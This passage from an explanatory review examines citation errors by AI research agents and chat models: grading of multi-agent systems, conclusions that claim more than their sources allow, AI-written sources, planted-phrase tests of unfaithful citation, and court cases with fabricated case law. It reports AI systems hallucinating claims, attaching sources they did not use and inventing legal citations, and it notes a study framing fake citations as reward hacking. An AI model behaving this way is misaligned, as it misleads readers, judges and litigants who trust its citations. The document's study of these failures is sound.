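1. The grader copies out every passage in the input that supports the sentence. Software confirms that the passages appear there word for word, and the grader decides whether together they entail the sentence. If they don't, the error is a hallucination.
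2. The grader identifies which citations belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages with no citation and repeats the entailment test on the rest. If the sentence now fails, the agent relied on uncited input.
4. It identifies the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is an uncited output.
5. It keeps only those passages whose citations all appear with the sentence, and tests once more. A failure here means insufficient citations, and a pass means that the agent made no mistake.

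The only test for a snippet is whether the full page supports it, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

Here, "hallucination" means a claim that is missing from the notes the model was given, even if the cited source supports it. In one case, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what shoppers would pay for safer food, and two points in the description appeared nowhere in the notes. Some of this material did appear in the cited study, which the model apparently remembered from training. Someone auditing only the final report might have accepted the sentence, even though the model hadn't relied on the notes for those points.

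### Which agents make the most mistakes?

Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions, took up to 10 sentences per agent from each, and discarded those that needed no citation.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
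| Planner | – (22.0% by a looser rule) | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The agents that handled one document at a time had the lowest error rates. The searchers in MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarize a single page, and their error rates were 0.9 and 14.9 percent. AI-Q uses a commercial search service's summary of all the pages returned for a query, and its error rate was 62 percent.

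The orchestrators of AI-Q and MS-Agent made fewer mistakes than the researcher agents below them, and a smaller share of those mistakes were hallucinations. In AI-Q, hallucinations were 79 percent of the researcher's mistakes and 31 percent of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they were 92 percent of the researcher's and none of the orchestrator's. The difference could come from the role or from the model, since both systems give the orchestrator a much stronger model. AI-Q, for example, uses GPT-5.2 for the orchestrator and the small Nemotron Nano 30B for the researcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, and hallucinations made up most of its mistakes at every stage. Hirsch and colleagues favor model strength as the main explanation, but acknowledge that only an experiment with the same model in different roles could settle the question.

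### Where the errors in the final report begin

Some of what a researcher agent writes never reaches the final report, so the team also traced errors backwards from the report. For each sentence that its citations failed to support, they tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had made no mistake, they followed the supporting passages to the agent that wrote them and tested it, continuing until they found an error or reached an original page. They took the text of the pages from the system's own logs, so paywalls, dead links and later edits could not distort the result.

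In AI-Q, 84.7 percent of the errors began at the orchestrator, 14.8 percent at the researcher and 0.4 percent at the searcher. In MS-Agent, 52.6 percent began at the orchestrator and the rest at the reporter. In TrajectoryKit, all of them began at the orchestrator. Citation recall on these 20 questions was 58.7 percent for AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit.

AI-Q's researcher gets 71 percent of its sentences wrong but is assigned only 15 percent of the errors in the report, partly because much of its work never reaches the report. The search for each error's source also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the error counts only against the orchestrator. The 84.7 percent attributed to the orchestrator is better read as the share of bad sentences in which it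 made a mistake, whether or not another agent had already made one.

Systems also differ in the kinds of error they make. In AI-Q, about 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors involved citations. The claim was in its notes, but the orchestrator dropped the reference, gave only some of the references or used a note that had none. In MS-Agent, 99 percent of errors involved citations, partly because the final report sometimes cited the system's internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95 percent of errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not give it.

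Errors that begin earlier can be harder to notice. In one AI-Q run, the search service summarized articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the commitment and cited the articles' URLs. The orchestrator condensed the researcher's note accurately and kept the citations. In another run, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on Google's cloud, including exact commands, and cited the real documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to one vague sentence about "scheduled bounds", which is harder to recognize as false than a made-up command.

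To check the method, two graduate students each labeled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q with one of the four errors, "no error" or "no citation needed," and a third settled disagreements. The automatic labels matched the final human labels on 76 percent of sentences, which is decent for a six-way choice, though the small sample means the true rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 88 percent. The method also agreed with people 75 percent of the time on which input sentences supported the target. Tracing an error through several agents repeats the test at each step, so mistakes can add up. The check didn't cover the other two systems.

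### Two small changes to AI-Q

Based on this diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues tried two repairs separately on the 50 English questions. One added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." The other removed the researcher's notes, which were AI-Q's least reliable text, and instead gave the orchestrator the most reliable text, the raw snippets from the pages that the notes cited.

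| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| With the added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |
| With snippets in place of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

Both raised recall by about 5 percentage points without lowering the benchmark's overall quality score. The evidence for that gain is weaker than the paper's wording suggests, because each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, nearly as large as the improvement. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't include one. The 6.5-point rise in precision from the snippets is somewhat better supported.

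The instruction reduced sentences with no citation, as intended, from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors. But citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 percent, so the other kinds made up a larger share than before. An orchestrator that has to cite something may be attaching an incomplete set of sources.

### How much of each source the writer sees

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, July 2026) varied the amount of source text the writer receives, rather than swapping notes for snippets. A small model with four billion parameters, running on a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 questions taken from recent research papers. It saw the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of each source. In half of the runs, the sources came from a search, and in the other half, they were the papers cited in the original research.

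| Characters shown per source | Claims with support, sources from search | Claims with support, the authors' own sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% |

With more text, the model's citations were more often right, and most of the gain came from the first extra 400 characters. At 1,500 characters, the rate was the same with search results as with expert-chosen sources. Scores from a second automatic grader also rose, from 44 to 61 percent with search results and from 42 to 65 percent with expert-chosen sources, but these differed by about 4 points at 1,500 characters.

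Showing the model more text didn't help it cite the right papers. The search found only 43 percent of the papers the authors had cited, and the model cited over 90 percent of those, so its coverage stayed near 40 percent regardless of the length of text it was given. A brief can have well-supported citations and still miss most of the relevant literature, which a score for citation support alone would not reveal.

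Chaganti also tried fixing briefs after the model wrote them, by dropping, rewriting or re-citing weak claims. In these runs, which used shorter briefs, support rose from 44 percent to 66–69 percent. But the share of the authors' papers that the briefs cited fell from 39 percent to 27–30 percent, because removing weak claims also removed good sources.

The study covers one small model and one collection of papers, and no person checked the graders' verdicts. The first 400 characters of a paper are mostly its title and the start of its abstract, so the benefit may come from reaching the paper's substance rather than from length. *WebCiteS*, an earlier study that Chaganti discusses, found instead that citation scores fell when models got full pages rather than selected extracts.

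His result is compatible with the fall in accuracy that Onweller and colleagues found with longer searches, because they increased the number of searches, while he increased the text from each source. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that gathers more pages may have to work from a shorter extract or summary of each. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but it would fit the low error rates that Hirsch and colleagues found for agents that handled one document at a time.

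## Can every citation hold up while the conclusion still misleads?

A research report can still mislead even if every sentence passes a support check. Its conclusion may claim more than its sources together allow (smoothing), which the check can miss because it covers one sentence at a time. The sources may be poor, since a bad page can support a sentence as well as a good one. The model may also have reached its answer without using the pages it cites.

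### How SmoothScore measures smoothing

Singha Roy and colleagues built SmoothScore to measure smoothing. A language model carries out all four stages of the measurement. One of their examples is a report on whether reinforcement learning will become the main way to improve reasoning models. The report focuses on reinforcement learning that rewards a model for answers software can check, such as solutions to math problems.

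1. **Extract the conclusions.** The model copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their caveats. One was that this kind of training "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training".
2. **Gather evidence on both sides.** One pass through the full text of every cited document collects findings that support the claim, and another collects findings that limit or contradict it. Here they found 61 and 77 items. On the supporting side, such training raised one model's score on a math contest from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. On the other side, a different model learned to reason well from only 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning.
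3. **Group the evidence by aspect.** Findings on the same point go together, whichever side they favor. For this claim, the aspects included gains on tasks with checkable answers, the need for a reliable checker, and cost.
4. **Score the claim from 1 to 5.** The score depends on the smallest repair that would make the claim faithful to the evidence. A claim that can stand as written scores 1, and one that needs an added caveat scores 2. A score of 3 means that something material, such as the scope or confidence, has to change. At 4 the conclusion has to become much narrower or openly mixed, and at 5 it needs replacing.

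This claim scored 2, although the model found more evidence against it than for it. Under the instructions, the score can't be decided by counting pieces of evidence. The report predicted only that the method would be *a* mainstream component, so evidence that other methods also work does not refute the claim. The claim did need a caveat about tasks with no reliable checker.

A claim from another report, on how AI systems can learn new tasks without losing old skills, scored 4. The claim was that protection for important parameters should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", but the report's own sources contained evidence that freezing them works.

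A report can also mislead by combining sound findings. Suppose one trial found that velorin, the fictitious asthma tablet, reduces severe attacks, and another found the same for a new inhaler. A report that recommends taking both as the most effective treatment could cite a good source for each, but neither trial tested them together.

### Smoothing in current systems

Singha Roy and colleagues scored reports from seven systems on 125 questions drawn from four collections of research tasks. Each range below gives a system's lowest and highest results across the four collections.

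| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited links opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 25–27% | 1–3% | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 23–32% | 2–4% | 9–19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% | 3–8% | 0.2–2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% | 5–9% | 1.1–3.5% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 59–68% | 7–13% | 0–0.5% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 29–74% |
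| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 23–35% | Unknown |

The researchers call a claim materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more. By that standard, every system smoothed at least a fifth of its claims on every collection. Gemini Deep Research had by far the highest rates and cited the most documents, averaging 31 to 49 per report. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but there was almost no such pattern among reports from the same system, so citing more documents probably isn't the cause.

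The percentages are less certain than they look in the table. Two of the paper's authors scored 73 claims by hand without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5, the automatic grader, gave the same score as the first author on 56 percent of claims and came within one point on 93 percent. The two authors agreed with each other about as often (58 and 96 percent). But the first author gave a score of 3 or more to only 62 percent of the claims that GPT-5 had scored that high.

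GPT-5 also exaggerated the gap between systems. The first author's average score was 1.96 for Luna and 2.71 for Gemini Deep Research, while GPT-5's averages were 1.71 and 3.04. GPT-5 graded OpenAI's model more leniently than the human did and Google's more strictly. When the researchers tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as graders, both put the two systems even further apart than GPT-5 did, which counts against favoritism as the explanation. All the graders ranked Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini in the same order as the human did, so that ranking is more reliable than the rates.

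The researchers also don't report how many of the smoothed claims would have passed an ordinary support check. A strict check would reject some of them. SmoothScore takes its evidence only from documents the report cites, so a report that cites nothing from the other side can score well. The method can therefore miss the one-sided answers that Venkit and colleagues measured, or the selective evidence of an AI debater.

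### Does reading the sources reduce smoothing?

On the largest collection, Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and in 45 of 65 reports it opened none. It worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which can easily leave out a study's limitations.

Claude's figures are lower still, but they count only the full pages it fetched. Anthropic encrypts its search results, so nobody outside the company can see how much text they contained. QUEST opened the most pages and still smoothed more than Luna. When QUEST visits a page, a second model reads it and passes on only an extract chosen to fit what QUEST is looking for.

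To test whether reading the sources helps, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 redo their reports on 61 questions. In some runs, the models got the full text of the documents they had originally cited and could not search. In some, the researchers told them to state the conditions behind each result, disclose disagreements between sources, and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion.

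| What the model was given | Luna: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and instructions cut smoothing by more than half, much more than either did alone. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation missing from its input, and may omit one that is there unless instructed to include it.

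Reports with lower scores may also be less useful. In the rewritten report on learning new tasks, the advice was changed to say that a system should protect useful parameters, whether by freezing them or by softer means, and this scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues maintain that the main advice stayed the same, but the original ruled out permanent freezing and the new version includes it as an option. The new claim is more accurate, but readers can no longer learn from it which method to choose. SmoothScore doesn't measure usefulness, so a system could lower its score by concluding very little.

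### When an AI wrote the source

A support check compares a claim with a page but doesn't establish who wrote the page or how they knew. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages among the sources that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited. They submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment through the products' ordinary web interfaces and collected 26,266 different sources. Their software could extract text from 19,154, of which Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 3,056 (16 percent) as AI-generated.

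The rates by engine were 27.8 percent for Copilot, 14.7 percent for Gemini, 9.4 percent for Perplexity and 7.3 percent for ChatGPT. These seem to be shares of all the sources an engine cited, including those whose text the software couldn't extract, so they aren't directly comparable with the overall 16 percent, which would be 11.6 percent on the same basis.

Most of the AI-written pages came from obscure websites. The 25 most-cited sites supplied nearly a quarter of all citations but only 2.9 percent of the sources that Pangram flagged as AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos looked for disclosures of AI use on 200 of the flagged pages and found none.

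These rates depend on the detector's accuracy. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, on 200 texts that people had written before 2022 and 200 that they generated with recent models. Neither detector made a mistake. Both did worse on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written content. Pangram missed 31 percent of these and GPTZero 30 percent, and the two disagreed on 19 articles. Nobody had confirmed that AI wrote all 105, so people may have written some of the articles counted as misses.

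Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16 percent as a lower bound because Pangram probably misses many AI-written pages. If it missed 31 percent of all such pages and never raised a false alarm, their true share would be about 23 percent. But false alarms could also mean that the true share is below 16 percent. Pangram made no errors on 200 human texts, but its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent, which would account for up to about 290 of the 3,056 flagged pages. The rate could be higher on kinds of writing that the test didn't include, such as company web pages, or on text that people have since edited with AI tools.

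Some of the flagged pages were in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. A scientist may have run a real trial and used a model to polish the English, or a model may have invented the whole text. The detector can't distinguish these cases, and the audit did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate.

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied Google AI Overviews on questions where bad advice could harm a person's health or finances. The overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even among documents with the same search rank. Most of the difference came from cited documents that were not among the retrieved search results. This doesn't show that Google's system cites pages because AI wrote them. AI-written pages may, for example, be newer or designed to answer common questions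 directly.

Checking whether a page adds evidence of its own is more useful than rejecting it just because an AI wrote it. If a model wrote two articles about velorin from the same press release, citing both adds no evidence beyond the release, and any error in the release will appear in both articles. A reader who wants to rely on the claim should look for the original trial.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

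A correct citation can still be unfaithful, because the model may have written the sentence from its parameters and attached a matching source afterwards. The text alone doesn't show whether this happened, so Wallat and colleagues designed a test that changes the documents.

The researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents and cite them. The model first answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words), and added it to the end of a passage that didn't support the statement. Then they asked the question again. If the model cited passages for their content, the addition should not have changed its citations.

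Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but had not been cited before, in 55 percent when the first answer had cited it for something else, and in 12 percent when it was a random passage. The researchers could match the original statement in only 63 to 70 percent of the new answers.

The 57 percent measures how often passages altered to attract a citation received one, although the abstract presents it as a share of citations that lack faithfulness. The figure doesn't show how many citations are unfaithful when the passages are unaltered. An ordinary support check would also catch the citations in this test, because the altered passages don't support the claims. The result matters because it suggests that matching words can attract a citation. If so, word matching could also produce citations that happen to be correct, which a support check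 would pass.

### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in "The Dark Knight" and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

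They also added a control that the original test lacked:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

For relevant passages that the model had not cited before, the effect was 9.1 to 14.8 percentage points on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 2.9 points on a fourth based on other web pages. The model almost never cited unrelated passages without the planted words.

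When words were planted in passages that the model had already cited for something else, the model cited 79 to 90 percent of these passages somewhere in its new answer. This is not strong evidence of unfaithful citation, because in the control, without the planted words, the model cited all of them. The researchers had selected the passages for having a citation. It is unclear how much this affects the original 55 percent, since Wallat and colleagues describe looking for citations attached to the planted statement, not anywhere in the answer.

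The two studies also differ in ways that could explain why the trap worked so much less often the second time. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the correct one. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the correct one. The studies used different models and retrieval methods too.

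Training a model to find correct answers didn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. Two fell for the trap about as often as the original model, and the third slightly more often. The study was large enough that it would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. But all the models were given the same five passages, so the study doesn't show how the agents cite when they search for themselves.

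### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. (Heuss also worked on the original planting test.) They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated document of the same form. They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other and measured whether it became more likely to start a citation or to end the sentence.

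The question was identical in both runs, but replacing the model's internal representation of the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The model's representation of the answer had less influence. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, and that this matching can run alongside the process that produces the answer.

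The experiment covers one small model and simple factual questions. It also can't fully distinguish recognizing relevance from merely matching names, because the unrelated documents were about different subjects. A document that mentions Uganda but doesn't name its capital would be a harder test.

### When faithfulness matters to a reader

Faithfulness matters little to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there, but more to one who takes the citation on trust. Wallat and colleagues are especially concerned about law and medicine, where a reader who opens the source may still be unable to judge whether it supports the claim. That reader also depends on the model having used the document properly.

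Faithfulness also matters for conclusions that rest on many studies. A model could correctly cite five favorable trials to support its conclusion that velorin works, but if that conclusion was already set before it processed the trials, it might have been the same given five unfavorable ones.

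## What do court cases show about fabricated citations?

Courts have produced the most detailed public record of what happens when someone relies on a fabricated citation. A lawyer signs each brief (a written argument) before filing it, the other side has a reason to read it closely, and the judge may explain in a ruling which citations were bad and how they got into the brief. A fabricated citation is also more serious in court than in most writing, because an American judge may have to follow an earlier decision, so citing one that doesn't exist amounts to making up law.

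### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. When Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their response. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find several of the decisions the response cited, so the court ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. ChatGPT's replies to the lawyers indicated that the cases existed, and they submitted copies that ChatGPT had also generated.

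In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a filing that cited nonexistent court decisions. He found bad faith, largely because the lawyers had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of rulings involving AI-fabricated material, lists at least six nonexistent decisions in the case.

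This was the first such case to become widely known, although Charlotin lists at least four earlier ones, from Brazil, Australia, Britain and the state of Maine. Castel attached one of the invented decisions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling as an example. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, then added the invented decision's full text and linked its citations to other fake cases. They fixed this within days.

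### More than 2,200 cases

Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches in Paris, records decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up. The software blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted 116 cases in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by late December. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), gave 1,600 in June 2026, and Mondaq (2026) gave 1,870 on 11 August. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, found 2,184 on 10 October, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper from the same month, gave the highest count, 2,203.

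Charlotin went from adding two or three cases a day to the database in September 2025 to five or six in December. The pace has since been steady, at about five a day both from December to August and from August to October, though articles about the database usually describe the problem as accelerating.

That pace is only a rough guide to how often courts find fakes. It may partly reflect how many entries one person can process, and Charlotin told Bloomberg that the work was "really starting to feel a bit too much". He also adds old decisions as he learns of them. Of the 2,203 cases, 939 date from before 2026, over 200 more than the whole database held in late December.

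Of the 1,600 cases in the database in June 2026, 1,116 came from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. The database relies partly on people submitting cases, so these figures also reflect where it is known. In Vaquill's October count, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers. Ninety percent of the law firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. This doesn't show that small firms submit such filings more often, because she had no figure for their share of all lawsuits.

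### What the database leaves out

The database has no count of filings, so we can't use it to calculate an error rate. Nobody knows how many briefs contained accurate AI-generated citations, or inaccurate ones that no one challenged. Some entries record only a warning, and in a few the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI.

The database probably underrepresents state courts. Most American lawsuits are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025). But about 720 of the 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026 were federal.

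The breakdown by type of error has a similar bias. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53 percent were citations to cases that do not exist, 26 percent misrepresented real cases, and 20 percent were false quotations. The share of fabricated cases looks larger when court cases are counted instead of errors. *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), from the conservative outlet Blaze News, gives roughly 1,500 instances of fabricated case law among about 1,800 court cases. These are probably counts of court cases with at least one such error, because the figures for the different types add up to well over 1,800.

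A database search is often enough to catch an invented case, but catching a misrepresented one requires reading it. Suppose opponents and judges caught 80 percent of invented cases but only 20 percent of misrepresented ones. LawDistrict's figures of 53 percent invented and 26 percent misrepresented would then imply a true ratio of 53/0.8 to 26/0.2, or about 66 to 130. Misrepresented cases would be about twice as common as invented ones, even though they appear about half as often in the record. Nobody has measured these detection rates, so the true ratio is unknown.

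### Fourteen invented cases out of sixty

The National Law Review (2026) describes the rulings in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark dispute in federal court in New York. In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, of which 14 did not exist and others came with misattributed quotations. He had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself.

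When Judge Katherine Failla ordered the defendant's lawyer to explain, his response contained another false citation. While she was deciding whether to punish him, he filed another brief with one more invented case. In February 2026, she struck out the defendant's filings and entered a default judgment, so the defendant lost without a ruling on the merits. It was enough that the lawyer knew his method would very likely produce fake cases and used it anyway; she didn't need to find that he knew these cases were fake.

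### One invented case, fourteen misdescribed ones

According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, the opponents in Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority, an Illinois case, noticed that a key case cited in a post-trial brief seemed "invented out of thin-air". The lead defense lawyer replied that this was one citation out of 58.

After a hearing, the opponents rechecked the brief and found 14 places where a cited case did not support the point it was cited for. The court called these "examples of non-existent quotes and fabricated holdings" (a holding is what a court decided on the legal question). The opponents also found AI errors in two of the defense's earlier filings.

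If each of the 14 places involved a different case, about a quarter of the 58 citations were bad. Only one, or less than 2 percent, cited a case that didn't exist, so someone who checked only whether the cases existed would have found the brief nearly perfect. The errors were clustered, which made the one invented case a good reason to distrust the other citations.

### A careful definition of "fabricated"

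In Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty (2026), federal magistrate judge Gabriel Gorenstein distinguished fabricated citations from other citation errors. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not at the location the lawyer cited and had nothing to do with her point. He fined her $2,500. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* quotes the ruling at length.

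His definition is narrower than the one in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), in which Princeton researchers tested chat models on legal drafting.

| Error in the citation | Fabricated under Gorenstein's definition? | Hallucinated in the Princeton test? |
|---|---|---|
| No such case exists | Yes | Yes |
| Real case that supports the point, but wrong volume or page | No | Yes |
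| Otherwise correct, but wrong case name | No | Yes |
| Real case on the topic, holding completely misdescribed | No | No |

Gorenstein had good reason to be cautious, because a person can mistype a page number, and only the most obvious fabrications prove that a lawyer never looked at the case. But neither count includes misdescribed holdings, which can mislead a judge just as badly. He noted that a citation with a misdescribed holding is "itself grossly misleading" and might deserve sanctions too.

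A corrected brief can still contain unsupported claims. In Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware case, the lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases, according to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026). Vaquill reports that in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, an Oregon case, lawyers deleted fake cases but left the statements of law that had rested on them, which the court called a coverup.

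### How often do legal tools get it wrong?

The best-known measurements are now old. Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked chat models questions about federal court cases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that the models hallucinated at rates from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2.

These rates measure how often the models gave false answers about real cases, not how often they invented citations. In one task, the models had to state a case's main holding from its citation and year. The Princeton researchers later checked 300 of those answers against Westlaw and confirmed only 42 as correct.

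Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Free?*, tested research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering, including Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries, although some of their makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations. These figures count queries, not citations, so the share of bad citations could be lower.

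Retrieval seems to change which errors are common. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense might answer that the courts are split and cite a real case that does not support that claim. This is one lawyer's experience, but it is consistent with earlier audits of answer engines, which found that links mostly worked but claims often lacked support.

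Charlotin's data can't really show whether specialized legal tools are more reliable than ordinary chatbots, though AFP's report says it suggests they are. By Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. Comparing the tools' error rates would also require knowing how many lawyers use each one.

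The newer tests cover general models. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They checked more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. About 25 percent of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated, compared with 1.23 percent from the best GPT-4o version, which dates from mid-2024, and 6.57 percent from GPT-5.1.

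The newest model did much better than the oldest but worse than one released over a year earlier, and the difference is too large to be chance. The researchers modeled their prompts on filings that had already got people into trouble, so the rates may be higher than for everyday legal questions. On the other hand, they didn't count misdescribed holdings.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Other courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 over 500 times, compared with only 105 times for one GPT-4o version. Obscure cases are harder to check because a lawyer is less likely to recognize them and know what they decided.

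*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a November study of models at different stages of training, reports a fabrication rate of 17.87 percent for legal prompts in its neutral condition, which had no cue to cite sources. This seems to be the share of answers with a fabricated citation, not the share of citations that were fabricated, so it isn't comparable with the Princeton rates. The rate may also be too low, because the automatic checks could not verify many legal citations and the main analysis didn't count those as fabricated.

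Neither test included Lexis or Westlaw products, so the 17–33 percent range is still the main published figure for such tools, though their makers have changed them since it was measured. Problems with these tools continue. In April 2026, a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. In the ruling, as quoted by Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

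### Who finds the errors?

Opponents often find fabricated citations and judges sometimes do, according to Bloomberg Government, but there are no good figures on how often each does. Pfefferkorn's 114 cases include errors that either side's lawyers or the court had found, but she didn't count each group separately. The cases below are limited to those where the accounts identify who noticed the error, so they aren't a representative sample.

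| Case | Who found the errors | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | Opponent | Before the judge ruled on the motion | $5,000 |
| Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority | Opponent | In answering the brief; 14 more after a hearing | About $60,000 |
| Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue | Opponent | Within about two months | Lost the case; $38,877.59 |
| Leiske v. Kidd | Opponent | Within five days | $2,500 |
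| Mercante v. Tarzia | Opponent | Before trial, while gathering evidence | No sanction |
| Louisiana injury case | Judge | While reviewing the motion | $1,000 and a course |
| Torres Campos v. Munoz | Opponent, after repeating them | On appeal, after a judge had signed them | $5,000 |

In several of these cases, people on the same side had a chance to catch the errors first. In Jordan, other partners had reviewed the brief, and the lead lawyer didn't consider reading the cases part of his job. In Leiske, a paralegal had gone through the citations. In the Louisiana case, a law clerk did find fabricated quotations in a draft, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them and filed the result without reading it.

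Court cases don't show that such internal checks are useless, because the public record leaves out the fakes that a colleague catches before filing. In some cases, an opponent caught a fake that a reviewer on the filer's own side had missed.

Judges also find errors without help. Bloomberg Government reports that Lee Dunst, a New York magistrate judge, discovered five nonexistent cases in one motion. In a Delaware federal case, the court itself found the false authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Judges complain that finding these errors takes time away from the disputes they are supposed to decide.

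### What checking costs

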